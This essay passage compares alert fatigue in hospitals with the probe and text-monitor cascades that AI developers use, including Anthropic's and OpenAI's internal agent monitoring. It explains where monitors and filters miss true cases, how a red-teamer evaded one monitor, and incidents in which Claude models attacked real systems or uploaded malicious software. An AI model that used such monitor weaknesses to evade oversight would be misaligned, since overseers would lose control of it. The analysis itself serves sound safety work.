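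Those counts include events that the drug may not have caused. The study was also observational, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for some of them. Even appropriate overrides of dose alerts in the same study were followed by 11.1 adverse events per 100 overrides, since a drug can be the best choice for a very ill patient and still cause an injury.

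*The national cost of adverse drug events* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2018) estimates the harm from wrongly dismissed alerts across US hospitals. Wang and colleagues report its result as about 57.6 million alerts dismissed in 2014, of which about 5.5 million were dismissed wrongly, leading to some 196,600 adverse events. These figures are rough because Slight and colleagues extrapolated from published rates and a sample of patients at one Boston hospital. If they are roughly right, more than 90% of dismissals were correct, but the rest still harmed many patients.

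### Why a habit that is usually right misses the rare true alert

Some of the wrong overrides in Leuven look just like the right ones. Among the 8,159 overrides of anticoagulant alerts that pharmacists reviewed, 88 concerned patients who did have orders for two anticoagulants at once, which carries a high risk of major bleeding. The prescribers had given the usual reason, "no concurrent therapy". When the pharmacists wrote to them, the doctors accepted the recommendation in all 88 cases, so the original overrides were probably oversights rather than deliberate decisions. Van De Sijpe and colleagues take these overrides as a strong sign of alert fatigue.

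Someone who always typed "no concurrent therapy" without checking would have been right in 98.9% of those 8,159 cases but would have missed all 88 cases of concurrent therapy. A high rate of appropriate overrides therefore can't show that people are checking. Nor do the 88 cases show how often prescribers miss a real danger, because prescribers also accepted about 1,500 anticoagulant alerts, some of which may have stopped a patient from receiving both drugs.

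Experience does little to correct such a habit. By the national estimate, only about one wrong override in 28 led to an adverse event. A doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert therefore usually sees nothing bad happen, just as after a correct dismissal, and has no reason to look harder next time.

*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) challenges this whole view. Judging alerts by their override rates assumes that people read the alerts and decide they are irrelevant, which is unlikely, according to the paper, when people get too many. In the Singapore study of catheter reminders, physicians dismissed 13% of the reminders in under a second. Those dismissals may have been right, but the physicians could hardly have considered the particular patient in that time.

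The Birmingham records also suggest that doctors were responding to allergy alerts in general more than to the facts of each case. Doctors there overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the hospital had a record of an earlier dose of the drug, and 98.8% when it had none. If they were overriding alerts because they knew the patient had tolerated the drug, the rate should have been lower without a record. This isn't conclusive, since patients may have taken the drug elsewhere, and many of the alerts without a record may have been irrelevant for other reasons.

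So the two views are compatible and differ mainly over what to fix first. Overriding can be the right response to bad alerts, and constant overriding can become a habit that extends to good alerts.

### What the view predicts for activation monitors

If the view is right, reviewers will respond to a probe's flags once enough of them are true, though it sets no threshold. Training reviewers or urging them to be vigilant should do little while nearly every flag is false, because their daily experience will contradict the advice. The clinical evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues found habitual dismissal at every level of seniority, so experience alone doesn't seem to prevent it, but they did not test training. In Rochester, training coincided with the removal of the alerts, so its separate effect is unknown.

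A developer who accepts this view would first find out why harmless cases set off the probe. Some causes might resemble those in Leuven. A probe could flag a request to attack a computer network when the system already has a record that the customer owns the network and has authorised the test. Or it could flag a dangerous command that the model considered but never ran. Checking for authorisation, or for whether the command ran, could remove false alerts without losing true ones, whereas raising the probe's threshold would usually remove some of both. Similarly, in Leuven, turning off the anticoagulant alert would have removed the warning for the 88 patients in real danger, but a narrower time window could have kept it.

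The comparison with allergies is limited because a user may be trying to deceive the developer, whereas a patient who has tolerated a drug isn't trying to deceive the hospital. If the developer suppressed flags for users whose earlier flags had proved false, someone who wanted to misuse the model could build up a harmless history first. It would be safer to base suppression on records that the user can't influence than on the user's own account or past behaviour.

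Hospital data can't easily separate this view from the fatigue view, because removing false alerts both lowers the number of alerts and raises the share that are true. A developer could change one without the other. In the earlier example, the monitor produced about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them true. Sending each reviewer a random half of their usual alerts would halve the load but leave the PPV at 0.9%. If fatigue is the problem, reviewers should then catch a larger share of the true cases they see. If the low PPV is the problem, that share should barely change.

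## The view that machines should sort alerts before any person sees them

In the hospitals described so far, the software sends its alert straight to the prescriber. Developers who build cascades put at least one more monitor between the probe and the person. If a case scores high enough, the system can also block the request or command by itself. On this view, good design can avoid the situation seen in hospitals, because nobody would have to dismiss a thousand false alerts to find nine true ones.

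A probe can also be allowed more false positives when it is part of a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a false positive does little harm if it only triggers further analysis, since that uses some computation but doesn't bother any user. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar case for letting the first monitor flag freely. Both groups were concerned with computation and needless refusals, but the same reasoning applies to reviewers' attention.

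Anthropic had another reason to want machines in this role. In its February 2026 risk report, the company described its employees' review of Claude Code's commands as weak even against simple disguises. It thought this was probably because such reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, so people are not very cautious.

### How accurate probes are at a usable threshold

Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe for high-stakes conversations had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tried as a text monitor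 caught 55%.

These results are compatible, because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would flag a third or more of harmless cases. A developer with a million sessions a day can use only the strictest thresholds. An AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of harmless cases score higher than a harmful one, which is about 50,000 in a million sessions.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate. McKenzie and colleagues made half of their test conversations high-stakes, which is sensible for comparing monitors but makes almost any monitor's alerts look trustworthy. The table applies a sensitivity of 43% and a false positive rate of 1% to a million conversations at other base rates.

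| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test data | 215,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 4,300 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 10 in a million | about 4 | about 10,000 | 0.04% |

The last row understates how well this particular probe would perform, since people often ask chatbots about their health and money, so high-stakes conversations must be fairly common. But the test data was also easier than real traffic, because the researchers removed conversations whose stakes were ambiguous, and real traffic has many of those.

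Probes improve when they are trained on examples from the setting where they will run. When McKenzie and colleagues added as few as 32 examples from the target data to the training set, their probe's AUROC rose noticeably. With more examples, the probe outperformed the best text monitor that used only a prompt.

Kramár and colleagues at Google took on a harder problem. They used the activations that a user's prompt produces in Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests from people defending their own networks. They set each monitor's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of its false-positive and missed-attack rates, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic. By this measure, their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as text monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

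A weighted error at a fixed threshold is more useful to an operator than AUROC, though it isn't enough on its own to calculate PPV. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on kinds of prompt missing from the training data, and found that older designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Their new designs largely fixed this, but did little against attackers who keep rewording a request until it gets through.

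The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic has the strongest published results. They set its threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, where success meant a harmful answer that the probe never flagged. This nearly matched a text monitor made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

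Even this probe, used alone, would give reviewers many false alerts to dismiss. In the earlier example, the same false positive rate of 0.1% produced about 1,000 a day.

### Adding a second monitor

Suppose the developer in that example passes the probe's flags to a text monitor before anyone sees them. The text monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

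| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| Flagged by the probe | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by the text monitor too | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

The reviewer who checked 50 alerts a day used to find one true alert every two days. That reviewer now gets about 18 alerts a day, eight of them true. The probe catches 90% of the bad sessions and the text monitor catches 90% of those, so adding the text monitor lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81%. On average, the other 19% of bad sessions never reach a person. A third monitor as good as the second would raise the PPV to about 99% and lower total sensitivity to 73%.

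The developer can recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe then caught 99% of bad sessions but flagged 5% of harmless ones, total sensitivity would rise to 89%. But the text monitor would receive 50,000 harmless sessions and wrongly flag 500 of them, and the PPV would fall below 2%. To bring the PPV back to 45%, the text monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%.

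Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of roughly this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In December 2025 they ran it on live traffic in shadow mode, in which classifiers score requests without acting on them. A probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

This system held up well against attackers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. But a system with a low refusal rate can still have a low PPV. If 10 queries in a million were truly dangerous, at least 490 of the 500 refusals in that million would be mistakes. The system would then be unusable as a source of alerts for people, even though it annoys very few users.

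### Which cases go on to the second monitor

In Cunningham and colleagues' system, every exchange that scores above the probe's threshold goes to the text classifier. The final score gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45, so the probe still affects the result after the classifier has read the exchange.

Kramár and colleagues instead apply two thresholds to the probe's score. The system treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash did alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The system saves money by relying on the probe alone at both extremes, so if the probe consistently gives some kind of harmless request a very high score, the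 system will flag it every time. To spare reviewers these false alarms, a developer would have to check the top of the range as carefully as the middle.

McKenzie and colleagues found it most reliable to send the text monitor the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median. This works when half the conversations are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the border between high-stakes conversations and the rest. In traffic with 10 bad sessions in a million, the median session is harmless, so the same rule would send the text monitor thousands of harmless conversations and leave the suspicious ones to the probe.

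### When both monitors are wrong about the same sessions

The 45% in the example assumes that the text monitor wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless sessions that the probe has already flagged. That is a strong assumption, because those sessions are unusual. A student might be writing attack code for a security course, or a novelist might be asking how a poisoner would avoid detection. A text monitor that flags 1% of ordinary sessions could easily flag half of these.

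| Share of the probe's false alerts that the text monitor also flags | False alerts left | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 100 | 7% |
| 50% | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the only alert the text monitor removes is one of the nine true ones. To know what reviewers will see, a developer therefore has to measure the text monitor's error rate on the cases the probe flags. Its error rate on general traffic could differ from that by a factor of a hundred.

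If the probe and the text monitor would each miss one bad session in ten, the cascade catches nine when they miss the same session and eight when they miss different ones. But no rearrangement of the two monitors would catch a session that both miss, and an attacker who discovers a wording that gets past both can use it again.

Some evidence suggests that probes and text monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by adding a text monitor to their probe, even when the text monitor was weaker than the probe.

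However, Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it covers the cases a monitor should catch, not the false alarms that would take up a reviewer's time. Their traffic figures are more relevant. The system flagged only about 1% as many queries as the probe passed on. Since nearly all of that traffic must have been harmless, the two can't have shared most of their false alarms.

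### Pipelines that end with a person

The company pipelines with the most published detail about human review use text monitors on the companies' own AI agents. OpenAI ran one for five months on its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK. It covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are full records of an agent's steps on a task. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misconduct such as sustained scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of those came from employees testing the system.

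That is about seven a day, which a small team could read properly, and fewer than one trajectory in 10,000. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees raised independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, objects that this reveals little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

The Claude Code pipeline that Anthropic described in February 2026 filtered alerts much more heavily before a person saw them. A text monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the tool produced for most employees, and flagged about 10,000 a week. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false positive and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. For the other flags, the researcher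 relied on Sonnet's filtering and summaries.

By April the monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic described them in more detail in a risk update. One monitor read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, while another also read the prompts. Each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. A further filter discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that read prompts. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week from the whole pipeline. They were still reading about 50 a week in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next risk report. By then the monitor that read prompts ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

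The alerts that reach these people may still be mostly false. OpenAI recorded no case at its top severity level, and as of February Anthropic had found no action that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it was looking for. If there are no true cases of the worst kind, every alert about that kind is false, however many filters it has passed. Reviewers in these pipelines see lesser misconduct, accidents and tests.

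Filtering also doesn't guarantee that people will judge the remaining flags well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate review of training environments, the tasks a model practises on during training. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or that a model could cheat, and people decided what to do about them. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed flags as false positives and left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have.

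The problems these reviewers were looking for were fairly common. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month, it found problems in more than 10% of those environments. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, so we can't compare them with prescribers. In response to the wrong dismissals, the company has tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

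### Blocking without a person

Reviewers who read transcripts afterwards can't stop an agent's actions, so cascade builders let the monitor intervene when an action is hard to reverse. The text classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can block commands, and in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers it blocked far more of the dangerous ones than the testers did. Anthropic also uses either these classifiers or sandboxes (sealed computing environments) for its most autonomous internal agents.

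In August 2026, Anthropic added another blocking classifier to the environments where it tests its models. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A reviewer who dismisses the alert by mistake may leave a fault unrepaired, but the classifier has already stopped that attempt. The announcement doesn't specify whether the classifier reads text or activations.

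Anthropic built it after several Claude models attacked the systems of real companies during cybersecurity tests. Their prompts had told them they were in an exercise with no internet access, but an outside partner had accidentally left the connection open. The models were running without the usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic later checked which monitors would have caught the three incidents it initially disclosed. The auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two, and the cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5, which read the model's inputs and outputs, would have blocked all three.

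A monitor that only reports afterwards did worse on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it. New text monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed this, because the reasoning repeatedly described the model's surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated that description as correct. The text monitor would have shared the model's error, so adding more monitors that read the same reasoning might not have helped.

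These results are retrospective, since the company tested its classifiers on only three incidents, all of which it had already studied. Automatic blocking also shifts the burden of false alarms onto users, who get a refusal instead of a question from a reviewer. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of their system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which was enough to limit its use. Users can at least complain about a wrongful block, but nobody is in a position to complain when a filter wrongly discards a true alert.

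### What the filters drop

The main objection to this view is that a case wrongly discarded by a filter never reaches anyone who might notice the mistake. When a prescriber overrides an alert, the override is recorded, so pharmacists in Leuven could go back through thousands of overrides and find the 88 patients with orders for two anticoagulants. Reviewers who work after a filter see only a short list, which looks the same whether the filter is working well or badly.

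Developers have tested the first monitors in their pipelines much more thoroughly than the filters that follow. In February, Anthropic reported that its main monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks and nearly all of several smaller sets. It had not evaluated the next filter, and GovAI makes this omission its central criticism of Anthropic's reporting. A later filter may discard an attack that the monitor flagged, so the useful figure is the share of test attacks that reach a person.

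Anthropic has published one small test of that kind. For the April update, it mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the pipeline surfaced four. With only five cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic also regularly adjusts its filters without measuring how many true cases each change causes them to miss.

A monitor flagged two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters, but neither flag reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the filter discarded them because it focuses on the gravest risks, such as sabotage. The filter worked as designed, but its designers had not anticipated this kind of accident. A person skimming the raw flags might have noticed a mass deletion, but with thousands of flags a week, they might just as easily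 have missed it.

Attackers can also target the weakest stage. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's pipeline, and the best strategy escaped the monitor that reads prompts almost every time. Attacks are also harder to catch in long transcripts. The same monitor caught 87% of the attacks in one difficult test set, but only 32% when each attack had 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript before and after it. Anthropic notes that this test is less like its real setup, where the monitor checks a long transcript many times.

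Some cases never reach even the first monitor. According to rud.is, Anthropic checks a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all occurred in the second category. Longer incidents are more likely to be sampled. If the system picked each step independently at the 0.2% rate, it would check at least one step in 18% of 100-step attacks and 86% of 1,000-step attacks, but it would rarely check any step of a short attack.

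A single setting can remove a class of cases from review. For eleven months to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors without its blocking classifiers for biological content. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no flags went to review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could check the traffic afterwards only because it still had the transcripts. A text monitor built on Claude Sonnet 5 read them and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 62 came from outside Anthropic's testing programmes, and the company found no worrying misuse in them, according to rud.is.

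The search for incidents like the Mythos 5 attack shows that a cascade can search a large set of transcripts but miss incidents outside that set. Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. An AI agent had helped choose which transcripts to scan, and it had overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The earlier search had missed it because no monitor had received the transcript.

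Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. People could not have done this, since one reviewer reading 50 transcripts a day would need about 500 years to get through the 9.2 million.

Finding all four again is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, and the first step would have dropped any incident that left no web address or similar trace. The second step, in which Claude judges what Claude has done, can also go wrong in its own way, just as the reasoning monitors would have missed the serious incident.

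People can find a filter's mistakes by reading a random sample of what it discards, but this takes longer when bad sessions are a smaller share of the discards. In the million-session example, the text monitor discards about one bad session a day along with 990 harmless ones, so a reviewer who read 50 of the discarded sessions a day would find a bad one about every three weeks, which is slow but possible. The probe discards one bad session a day among nearly a million, so the same reviewer would need about 55 years to find one.

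## How often must an alert be right before people act on it?

Both the fatigue view and the view that bad alerts are at fault predict that reviewers will respond better when more of their alerts are true, but neither specifies how high the PPV must be. Developers need a figure because raising the PPV takes extra computation and, as with a second monitor, usually loses some true cases. They can calculate the PPV at which an alert becomes worth opening, but they need evidence to find the PPV at which people open it, and the two figures may be far apart.

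### When an alert is worth opening

Suppose that reviewing an alert costs C and that, if the alert is true, the review averts a loss of L. Reviewing a false alert averts nothing, so the average review averts PPV × L. It is worth doing when

PPV × L > C, or equivalently PPV > C / L

If a review costs $100 and averts a $10,000 loss when the alert is true, it is worth doing at any PPV above 1%. If it averts a $1 million loss, the threshold falls to 0.01%. When the stakes are high enough, it is therefore worth reviewing alerts that are nearly always false.

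The single monitor in the earlier example had a PPV of 0.9%, slightly too low to justify the reviews at $10,000 per case. Reviewing its 1,009 daily alerts would cost about $101,000 and avert at most $90,000. At $20,000 per case, the same reviews would be well worth the money.

L is usually smaller than the harm a bad session could do, because a reviewer may open a true alert and not realise it is true. In the Claude Code experiment, testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A reviewer who did no better would avert $1,360 of a $10,000 loss on average, which raises the threshold from 1% to about 7%. A true alert may also come too late or repeat what staff already know. For example, a probe may correctly flag a session that another monitor has already blocked, which averts no further harm.

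C can be larger than the reviewer's wages because opening one alert can mean leaving another unread. If 1,000 alerts arrive and a reviewer has time for 50, the reviewer should start with those for which PPV × L is highest. An alert with a PPV of 0.1% and $1 million at stake is worth $1,000 on average. One with a PPV of 1% and $10,000 at stake is worth $100, although it is ten times as likely to be true.

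Acting on an alert without checking it requires a much higher PPV than reviewing it does. Suppose that suspending a harmless user by mistake costs $1,000, and that a $100 review always reaches the right answer. Suspending every flagged user without review then costs an average of (1 − PPV) × $1,000 per alert, which is less than the cost of a review only when the PPV is above 90%. If ignoring a correct alert costs $10,000, the best policy is to ignore alerts with a PPV below 1%, review those between 1% and 90%, and act immediately on the rest.

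Under this rule, reviewers would open either every alert of a given kind or none, because alerts with the same PPV and the same stakes are equally worth opening. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use automated aids, similarly describes a rational operator who could calculate a threshold from the aid's accuracy and the consequences of errors, then always follow or always ignore the alarm.

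### What people do when many alarms are false

Most people don't behave like that. Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect, a term Schuler traces to Breznitz (1984). The problem is hard to avoid because even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold often has a low PPV, as Getty, Swets and colleagues pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995).

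Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. According to Schuler, the other 10% ignored the alarms when 25% were true and responded to all of them when 75% were true.

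Researchers call the majority's behaviour probability matching, and it also appears in simpler tasks. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of guessing which of two lights will come on, when the green one comes on 70% of the time and the blue one 30%. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses green on 70% of trials and blue on 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

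Matching would lead a reviewer of rare events to miss nearly all the true alerts if the reviewer can't tell them from false ones before opening them. A reviewer who opens 0.9% of the alerts would then open 0.9% of the true ones. The table shows the result for the monitors in the earlier example.

| | PPV | Bad sessions that reach the reviewer | Bad sessions opened by a reviewer who opens everything | Bad sessions opened by a reviewer who matches |
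|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.9% | 90% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Probe and text monitor | 45% | 81% | 81% | 36% |
| Three monitors | 99% | 73% | 73% | 72% |

Each extra monitor in a cascade reduces the number of true cases that reach the queue, so a reviewer who opens every alert sees fewer of them. But extra monitors also raise the PPV, the share of alerts that are true cases. If reviewers open a share of alerts equal to the PPV, this multiplies the number of true cases they open. A developer therefore needs to know how its reviewers respond to PPV to choose the best cascade.

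The 0.8% is an extrapolation, since 25% is far above the probe's PPV. Also, these participants could only obey an alarm or ignore it, which gave them good reason to ignore some, but a reviewer can open an alert to check it without committing to act on it.

People ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, in which participants supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The alarms had PPVs from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alarms, some ignored nearly all of them at PPVs of 50% or below. When they could look up whether an alarm was true, they ignored dramatically fewer, even after the researchers made checking more laborious. But participants went back to ignoring alarms when the second task became more demanding.

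That last result could be rational. A busy person gives up more by stopping to check, so C is higher and the PPV must be higher to justify the interruption. The experiments can't show whether people would keep checking for months at a PPV of 1% if they weren't being scored or watched.

Schuler also pooled results from many experiments in which people did two tasks at once. As PPV rose, participants gradually obeyed a larger share of alarms without checking them (regression slope 0.74) and checked a smaller share (slope −0.52). When PPV was low, they often checked alarms instead of dismissing them.

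### Trusting a monitor that stays silent

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two ways people use a monitor. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions when it doesn't. An earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that the two might be separate kinds of trust.

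Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means relaxing when there is none. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) tested how both depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. Compliance depended only on PPV, but reliance depended on both. False alarms therefore made people less willing to act on an alarm and less willing to relax when there was none.

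False alarms can interfere with a person's other work too. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which Schuler reviews, participants steered a moving target on a screen while an automated aid watched for faults. Those whose aid gave many false alarms steered worse than those with no aid.

For an AI service, reliance may be the harder problem. In the example with 10 bad sessions in a million, the monitor misses one bad session among nearly 999,000 unflagged sessions, so its NPV is 99.9999%. But a monitor that flagged nothing would have an NPV of 99.999%. Staff who assume that unflagged sessions are harmless will almost always be right whether or not the monitor works, so they can't learn to doubt it from daily experience. In the laboratory, misses are common enough for people to notice. Schuler reports that Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that participants changed their behaviour markedly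 in response to small differences in NPV.

### Where the figure of 70% comes from

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon gathered 35 results from 20 experiments and compared how well people performed with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid. Performance fell as the aid became less reliable. The aid helped overall when its reliability was above about 70%, but below that, people would have done better alone. This looks like the threshold that a developer needs, although Schuler reports that reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, so other differences between the experiments mattered at least as much.

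The 70% threshold marks where an aid starts to improve performance, but people may keep using an aid that falls below it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to pick out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. Half had an aid with a PPV and NPV of 90%, which was more accurate than they were. For the other half, both values were 70%, and the aid was designed to be less accurate than they were. Students with the better aid followed it too little, while those with the worse aid still used it. Feedback on whether each decision was right improved students' use of the better aid but didn't stop them from using the worse one.

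Reliability also differs from PPV. In an earlier experiment, Dixon and Wickens tested an aid that had to detect ten system failures. One version added five false alarms and another missed five failures, and they described both as 67% reliable. The first had a PPV of 67%, while the second had a PPV of 100% because it gave no false alarms.

The gap between reliability and PPV grows large when bad cases are rare. If reliability means the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, the monitor in the million-session example is 99.9% reliable, because it passes nearly all the harmless sessions. That is well above the 70% standard, but its PPV is only 0.9%.

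The comparison with unaided work also fails for AI systems, because no team can read a million sessions a day the way a student can inspect each product without help. If reviewers didn't use an imperfect monitor, they would have to rely on a small random sample, which would almost never include a bad session.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis alerts provide evidence from real work. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that mortality increases by 4% for each hour that treatment is delayed. A first check of the patient is a small burden compared with that harm, so by the C / L rule even a fairly imprecise alert should be worth checking. These alerts also resemble a probe's flags more closely than drug alerts do, because many come from a statistical score with an adjustable threshold.

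The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic Systems. Its first version, released in 2018, used a form of logistic regression, as a linear probe does, but on hospital records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had checked it. Wong and others published an external validation in 2021 and found that the model was poor at telling patients with sepsis from other patients. Later results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

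Some of the model's correct alerts were also of little use. In the opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports that the model's apparent accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when evaluators used only data from before staff had ordered a blood culture. Much of its success had come from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, and alerts for these patients do little to prevent harm. Mirugwe also writes that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, though that figure is second-hand.

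In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version had a PPV of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

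In those figures, each visit is one case, and the model counts as right if sepsis developed at any time after its first alert. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alert, and required sepsis to follow within 12 hours, the PPV fell to between 3% and 5%. Staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

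Nurses at a hospital that shows one alert per visit would have a very different experience from nurses at one that shows every alert, even with the same model and threshold. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value remained low.

A hospital with a higher sepsis rate can have a lower PPV. After exclusions, 4.1% of visits at the University of Michigan involved sepsis, and the PPV there was 13%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of visits involved sepsis, but the PPV was 20%, because the model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. Developers can't assume that a PPV measured on one service will hold on another.

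A doctor's response to an alert can also affect whether the alert is counted as true. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and the patient also showed signs of organ failure. A doctor who responded to a false alert by ordering both could cause it to be counted as true. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this rarely happened. AI monitors would have the same problem if the only record of whether a flag was true were the reviewer's verdict.

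Wong and colleagues didn't measure how staff responded or whether patients did better. The most encouraging results on both questions come from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises two years of data from five hospitals, during which the system produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

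The true PPV could be as low as 34%, if none of the unevaluated alerts were true, or as high as 45%, if all of them were. Either way, clinicians responded to almost nine in ten alerts, though more than half were false. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* quotes the researchers as saying that users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

The system's success can't be credited to precision alone. The developers worked with clinicians on the design, which Mirugwe thinks was a major reason for the success. At one hospital, for example, they delayed the alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, at the staff's request. A hospital with a different workflow might get fewer responses at the same PPV.

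Freethink also reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This association doesn't show that quick confirmation reduced deaths, because wards that respond quickly may give better care in other ways, and a patient with obvious sepsis may get both a quick confirmation and quick treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the system in 2026, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

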